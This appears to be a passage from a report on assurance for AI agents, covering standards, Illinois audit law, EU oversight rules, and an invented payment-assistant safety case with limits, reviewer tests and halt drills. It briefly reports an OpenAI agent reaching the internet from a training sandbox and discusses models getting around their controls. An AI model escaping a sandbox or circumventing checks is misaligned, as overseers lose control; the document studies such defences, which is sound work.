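TR 5469 can inform a safety argument but doesn't settle it. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, from the testing and certification company Nemko, explains that the document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no mandatory requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set some mandatory requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part of TS 22440, keeps the same three cases and says that engineers should use the document together with existing functional-safety standards. TS 22440 has been slow to arrive, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems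 — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

### What an outside audit examines

California and New York require large AI developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks, but rely on them to report on their own compliance. Illinois has added third-party audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from transparency to verification.

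The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, applies the audit requirement to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its controls.

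Each year, an independent auditor must examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

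An audit of this kind can reveal that a developer did not assess its last two models, despite claiming to assess every new one. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. These rules give the auditor some independence, though the developer still chooses whom to hire. The developer can also require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes, which protects secrets but makes a thorough audit slower.

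The audit compares the developer's conduct with the law's requirements. The bill doesn't require the auditor to test a model or measure how often a safeguard fails. A developer could set a lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities, follow it and receive a good report.

The audit also covers only the developer, not the systems its customers build. If the payment assistant runs on an audited developer's model, the auditor will not have seen the vendor register, the checking program or the clerk. A theft of 9,000 euros is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The company using the assistant can cite the audit as evidence about how its supplier manages the model, but its claim about unregistered accounts needs evidence from its own system.

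### Which texts require proof that a safeguard works?

A safeguard can exist on paper without doing much. These official texts differ in how much evidence they require that it works:

| Text | Main safeguard | Evidence that it works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Automatic limits | The broker's own annual review and its chief executive's certificate | In force |
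| FDA guidance | Review by a health professional | Information that makes review possible, with usability tests in some cases | Current, but not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, with two people for biometric matches | Oversight must be effective, but the article gives no measure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CISA guidance | Human checks and conventional failsafes | Tests of how the AI system affects safety | Advice |
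| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | In one of its three cases, a safety function without AI | None required, because the report is informative | Published, with a successor in preparation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audit | A signed report on compliance and internal controls | Audits start in January 2028 |

The market access rule comes closest to requiring continuing proof. Its controls are also the easiest to test, because a broker can send an oversized order to a test system and see whether they reject it. Even so, the broker assesses its own controls, and the rule sets no maximum failure rate.

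Article 14 requires more, since oversight that never catches anything is hardly effective. But its only standard for performance is the word "effectively". In the experiments on human reviewers, some groups refused 14% of dangerous requests and others up to 76%. Reviewers at either rate could have a manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the article doesn't specify which rate is good enough.

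*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with requirements like Article 14's. An inspector can test whether a stop button halts the system, but cannot tell from the product whether an employee will press it in time, because that depends on the employee's training and workload and on how rarely the system goes wrong.

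### The dispute over oversight mandates

Critics of these mandates argue that human oversight gets weaker just as people come to depend on it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the accuracy-trust paradox. People trust a more accurate system more and are then less likely to notice when it fails, so a more capable system is harder to supervise. The experiments on rare targets in visual searches are consistent with this argument.

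The current text of Article 14 names automation bias and warns of over-reliance, so it doesn't fit the post's further complaint that the article fails to acknowledge such problems. The post has a stronger case that the article doesn't seriously address them. The article's direct response is to help people "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely, and the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

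Another objection is that requiring human oversight can shift blame to the overseer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions for using it. It also reports practitioners' view that oversight can't address every problem and depends on the overseer's AI literacy, training and authority. An employee without that authority could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

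Legislators have several reasons for keeping people involved anyway. According to the recitals reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, overseers should be able to make informed decisions about when to intervene, and to stop a system that does not perform as intended. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so legislators did not intend oversight to replace those requirements. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies two further arguments in fairness research: people can reduce errors and bias in AI systems, and assigning oversight to a person makes somebody accountable.

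The argument from error reduction depends on how many errors people catch, and the measurements so far are mostly discouraging. The argument from accountability requires a person with real control, even if that person catches few errors. The experiments also did not measure the benefit of letting affected people contest decisions. If a system wrongly rejects a loan applicant, the applicant can point out the mistake, and an official with the power to reverse the decision can correct it, even if the official would never have noticed it alone. This is a good reason to require the power to override, though it helps only when the harm is reversible and the person affected knows about it.

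The FDA's reliance on professional review also serves to limit regulation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the agency's commissioner as saying that the January revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It adds that the agency issued them without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. Lighter regulation is reasonable where doctors catch the software's mistakes, but where they don't, the exemption replaces the regulator's check with a weak one.

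The critics' evidence supports measuring oversight more than abolishing it. A bank preparing for Article 14 could mix deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and report how many its loan officers reverse, though the article doesn't require this. A regulator could use the results to judge whether the officers oversee the system "effectively", and the postponement to December 2027 leaves time to collect them.

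## How is such a claim written, tested and kept up to date?

Official texts leave most of the measuring to the organisation deploying an agent, so it has to decide what to claim and then defend that claim. The payment assistant is a worked example. The company and all its figures, including the test results, are invented.

### The top claim

The company handles 100,000 invoices in two years. It counts a payment as wrong if it goes to the wrong party, is for the wrong amount, repeats an earlier payment, or pays for something the company never received. It claims that the assistant will:

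- send no money to an account missing from the vendor register
- release no more than 400,000 euros a day without a person's review
- make no more than 200 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices, as long as nobody is attacking it

The first two parts are hard limits, which must hold even if an attacker controls the model. The third part relies partly on the model, because the number of wrong payments depends on how many the model proposes. The claim specifies the versions of the model and the rules. It assumes that only authorised staff can change the register and that the bank carries out instructions as received.

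Five subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | What it says | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every payment passes through the checking program | The bank's list of credentials, and a daily comparison of bank statements with the program's log |
| Correctness | The program applies the rules as written | Tests, code review and a machine-checked proof |
| Adequacy | The rules address the harms the company has identified | A list of harms, each with a rule, a reviewer or a loss that the company accepts |
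| Review | Clerks catch about 90% of the wrong payments they see | 300 planted errors |
| Response | Staff can halt all payments within ten minutes | Timed drills, including at night and at weekends |

### Where the subclaims are weakest

A critic of the coverage subclaim could object that the company can list only the routes to the bank that it knows about. If bank statements match the program's log for a year, nobody used another route that year, but a forgotten online-banking login may still work. The company can ask the bank for every active credential and pay testers to look for others, but it can't prove that no other route exists.

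Correctness is easier to support. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, points out that engineers can test a deterministic layer separately from the model, using tests with predictable results. A few good results from a model provide much less assurance than they would for ordinary code. But tests that check one payment at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two arrive at once. For example, if the assistant has already paid out 391,000 euros today and two payments of 9,000 euros arrive together, the program may check both before it updates the total. Each payment then appears to fit within the limit, but together they exceed it, bringing the day's total to 409,000 euros.

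The adequacy subclaim depends on how well the company looked for possible harms. Bloomfield and Rushby point to System Theoretic Process Analysis, which searches for harm caused by interactions between people, software and organisations, as well as by broken parts. They report that researchers who applied it to a drug-monitoring system and a face-recognition system found hazards in both that nobody had recognised. But no method can show that a list of harms is complete. For example, the company might not foresee that a supplier could split a false bill for 36,000 euros into four invoices of 9,000 euros, each below the threshold for review. Once somebody thinks of this, the company can add a rule that totals each vendor's recent invoices.

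One objection to the response subclaim is that a halt that works in a drill may fail in an emergency. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

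OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it so that output also stops if the system goes down. The payment company should likewise make its checking program stop paying whenever it loses contact with the halt switch.

The review subclaim needs the most measurement. How much depends on it becomes clear from the expected number of wrong payments.

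### 73 wrong payments

The company estimates what happens to 100,000 ordinary invoices when nobody is attacking:

| Stage | Wrong payments |
|---|---|
| The model proposes | 500 |
| The rules stop | 400 |
| Remaining after the rules | 100 |
| Of these, paid without review | 70 |
| Of these, sent to clerks | 30 |
| Clerks miss 10% of the 30 | 3 |
| Total paid | 70 + 3 = 73 |

Each of the 70 unreviewed payments is at most 10,000 euros, so together they cost at most 700,000 euros. The three that the clerks miss are each larger than 10,000 euros and have no upper limit, so they could cost more than the 70 combined.

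Better review by clerks would hardly change the number of errors that get through. Perfect clerks would reduce it from 73 to 70, and clerks who approved everything would raise it to 100. If better rules stopped 450 errors instead of 400, and the same share of the rest went to clerks, the number would halve to 36.5.

The figure of 73 combines four estimates, so the company checks it by auditing 5,000 payments chosen at random. It finds four wrong, or 80 per 100,000, which is close to the calculated figure. But with four errors in the sample, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.2/n, or 183 per 100,000. The company therefore claims no more than 200 wrong payments per 100,000, although it expects 73.

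### When a thief writes the invoices

None of those rates applies under attack. As with the two-channel theorem, the model's failure rate is no longer part of the calculation once an attacker controls the model. The rules stopped 80% of accidental errors, but a thief who knows the rules will avoid triggering them. The clerks' miss rate comes from planted errors, which may be easier to spot than a careful fraud.

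Under the hard limits, the thief still needs an account in the vendor register, perhaps obtained by working with a real supplier, and can take at most 400,000 euros a day in unreviewed payments (40 payments of 10,000 euros).

A computer can send 40 payments in seconds, so even a halt within 35 seconds may come too late to save the first 400,000 euros. A halt mainly prevents the thief from taking another 400,000 the next day. How soon somebody notices the attack therefore matters most. If it starts on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the thief can use the daily limit on four calendar days and take 1.6 million euros.

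The words "a day" are also ambiguous. If the total resets at midnight, a thief can take 400,000 euros just before midnight and another 400,000 just after. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this and reduces the possible loss over that weekend to 1.2 million euros.

Neither version covers payments that a clerk approves. If a clerk approves a false invoice for 200,000 euros, that loss comes on top of the 400,000. The company could add a separate daily limit for reviewed payments, which only a second person could raise. If that limit is too low, it will delay payments to real suppliers at the end of the month.

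### Measuring the reviewers

To measure how many errors the clerks miss, the company plants 300 wrong payments among the real ones over two years. If a clerk approves one, the software blocks the payment. The clerks approve 30 of the 300, so the estimated miss rate is 10%.

Chance could have made the result better or worse than the clerks' true rate. The standard error of the estimate is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

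Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 6.6% to 13.4%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small percentages, gives about 7% to 14%. At those rates, the clerks can expect to miss between two and four of the 30 wrong payments that reach them.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the test can also mislead if the mix of planted errors differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose that 150 of the planted errors were duplicate invoices and the other 150 were invoices for goods that never arrived. The clerks might have missed 3 of the duplicates (2%) and 27 of the invoices for missing goods (18%). If most of the real errors are for missing goods, the true miss rate is nearer 18% than 10%, and outside the interval. The company should plant each type of error in the same proportion as it occurs among the errors that get past its rules, and report the miss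 rate for each type separately.

Planting errors also makes them more common. If the clerks review 5,000 real payments in those two years, 30 of which are wrong, the error rate is 0.6%. The 300 planted errors raise it to 330 in 5,300, or about 6%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the clerks may do worse after the test ends. One solution is to keep planting errors at the same rate, so that the clerks always work under the conditions in which the company measured them.

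*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists authority among the things people need to intervene effectively. A planted error is a poor test of that authority, because a clerk who refuses an invoice the company made up faces no complaint from a supplier.

### "A human is always in the loop"

In this system, 70 of the 73 wrong payments never reach a person, so it would be false to say that a human is always in the loop, as many companies would. Even if it were true, it would be a poor security claim, because readers couldn't tell from it whether the person catches most errors or approves everything.

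A sound claim would read, "A clerk reviews every payment above 10,000 euros. In our latest test, clerks missed 30 of 300 planted errors." A critic can ask how the company chose the errors, repeat the test, or point out that smaller payments get no review.

An accurate number can also mislead. With 73 wrong payments in 100,000, the company could advertise its assistant as 99.9% accurate. This claim would leave out a possible loss of more than 700,000 euros and imply that the figure would hold under attack.

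### What survives a model update

The evidence describes a system with a particular model, and the company may not control when that model changes. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that many applications depend on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. Paying for a fixed version can reduce this problem, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

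*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method that marks each part of an assurance case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise" after a change. For a new model in the payment assistant, the marks might be:

| Evidence | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and proof of the checking program | Reuse | The program is the same |
| The bank's list of credentials | Recheck | Someone may have added access during installation |
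| Halt drills | Recheck | The new model may run on a different service |
| The model's 500 errors | Revise | The new model has its own error rate |
| The 80% of errors that the rules stop | Revise | The new model makes different errors |
| The clerks' 10% miss rate | Revise | Different errors reach the clerks |

The 80% needs revising, which is easy to overlook because the rules have not changed. The rules are good at catching obvious errors, such as an amount that doesn't match the purchase order, and a better model may make fewer of those. Suppose the new model makes only 250 errors per 100,000 invoices, half as many as the old one. If the rules stop only 60% of them, 100 still get through, the same number as before.

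The company can easily test the new model on old invoices, because it already knows which of those payments were right. It can run them through the new model and the rules without sending any money. The sample has to be large. In 2,000 invoices, the model might make 10 errors, of which the rules stop 8. The rules would then have stopped 80% of the errors, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be useful. With 20,000 invoices, 100 errors and 80 stopped, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

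An update can also change what the rest of the system receives. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that preserves a component's interface contract (what other components can expect from it) may need only local re-assurance, while a change to the boundary between components may invalidate several claims. If the new model fills in the same fields for each payment, the evidence for the hard limits still applies. If it starts combining several invoices into one payment, the company has to reconsider the rule that matches each payment to a purchase order, the threshold for review, and the planted errors.

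Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds an estimate of how much effort each piece would take to renew, so that software can repeat the easy checks and people can concentrate on the demanding ones.

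Somebody still has to decide which changes are big enough to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every certification specify the model version, the safety configuration and what counts as a material change, but finds no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification. A cautious rule for the payment assistant would be to renew the marked evidence after any change to its model, instructions or tools.

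### Signs that an assumption is failing

Assumptions can also fail between updates. A safety performance indicator is a measurement that detects this while the system is running. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reports that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators to reveal possible violations of safety claims. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), each indicator is linked to the claim, assumption or evidence it concerns, so people know which part of the case to re-examine when its value changes.

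The payment assistant handles about 1,000 invoices a week. The company might choose these indicators:

| Indicator | Subclaim | Normal level | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments on the bank statement that the program did not release | Coverage | None | There is one |
| Wrong proposals that the rules stop | Correctness and adequacy | 4 a week | There are 10 in a week, or none for two weeks |
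| Invoices for 9,000 to 10,000 euros from one vendor | Adequacy | At most 1 a month | There are 3 in a month |
| Planted errors that the clerks miss | Review | 4 of every 40 | They miss 8 of 40 |
| Time to halt payments in a drill | Response | 3 minutes | It takes more than 10 |

If the rules normally stop four wrong proposals a week, they will stop ten or more by chance in about one week in 120, which is rare enough for the company to investigate each time. But the indicator reacts slowly to moderate changes. If the model's errors doubled, the indicator would have only a 28% chance of raising the alarm in any given week, and would take three or four weeks on average to do so.

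A fall to zero may mean that the model has improved or that the checking program has stopped checking, so it may be worse than a rise. If the count averages four a week, two weeks with none would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 such periods.

The company can also use indicators to update its confidence in a claim automatically, as in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). It is hard to decide how much weight to give old results. Suppose the clerks missed 30 of the first 300 planted errors and then 8 of the next 40. The overall miss rate is 38 of 340, or 11%, which looks normal. But the rate for the latest 40 is 20%, and if the true rate were still 10%, a result at least that bad would occur only about 4% of the time. A company that only updates a running average may therefore notice much too late that its clerks are tired.

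### Assurance 2.0, the BIG argument and living cases

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases (assurance cases about safety) in 1965, after a fire at Windscale in 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* how other British industries, including offshore oil and the railways, followed after their own accidents. They also acknowledge that a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Critics say there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating.

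Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), addresses part of this problem. Its users search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. This counters confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports a conclusion. Users also favour deductive steps, in which the claim must be true if the subclaims are. The payment assistant's first hard limit suits a deductive step well. If every payment passes through the program, the program correctly refuses unregistered accounts, and nothing alters a payment afterwards, then no money can reach an unregistered account.

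*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the method considers a case from three perspectives. The positive perspective is the argument itself, the negative is the search for defeaters, and the residual covers unresolved doubts that somebody must accept. In the payment case, a director might have to sign a statement accepting the risk that an undiscovered bank login exists.

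A simpler approach counts resolved defeaters, for example 9 out of 10. The count can't measure how much confidence has increased, and it gives a minor gap in the tests the same weight as an unknown route to the bank. Assurance 2.0 doesn't provide a passing score either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, leaves practitioners to set thresholds that suit the system and its risks.

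The BIG argument is more about what a case should cover. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and it combines four arguments, covering ethics, the safety of the whole system, AI models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models. It would add questions that the payment company's five subclaims leave out. For example, the rules might delay payments to small suppliers more often because their invoices have unusual layouts. No money would go to the wrong place, but the suppliers might struggle to pay their staff.

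Both methods can produce a document that goes out of date. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a "living" safety case that software builds from machine-readable statements. Each statement records a property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions, a description and the evidence. The evidence includes a digest of the exact file tested, so old results won't match a new file. A program compares the statements with a policy and blocks any release that doesn't comply.

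This would suit the payment company's checking program, which changes often and can be tested automatically. It would work less well for the model, because a company that rents a model over the internet has no file to compute a digest from. An automatic gate also enforces only the requirements in its policy, so it could approve a release with a harm that nobody had listed. The company could combine the methods, using the BIG argument to decide what to cover, Assurance 2.0 to challenge the result, and a living case to keep the evidence current.

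OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The payment company has an easier task, because a model's new abilities can't raise the company's 400,000-euro limit unless they help the model get around the checking program.
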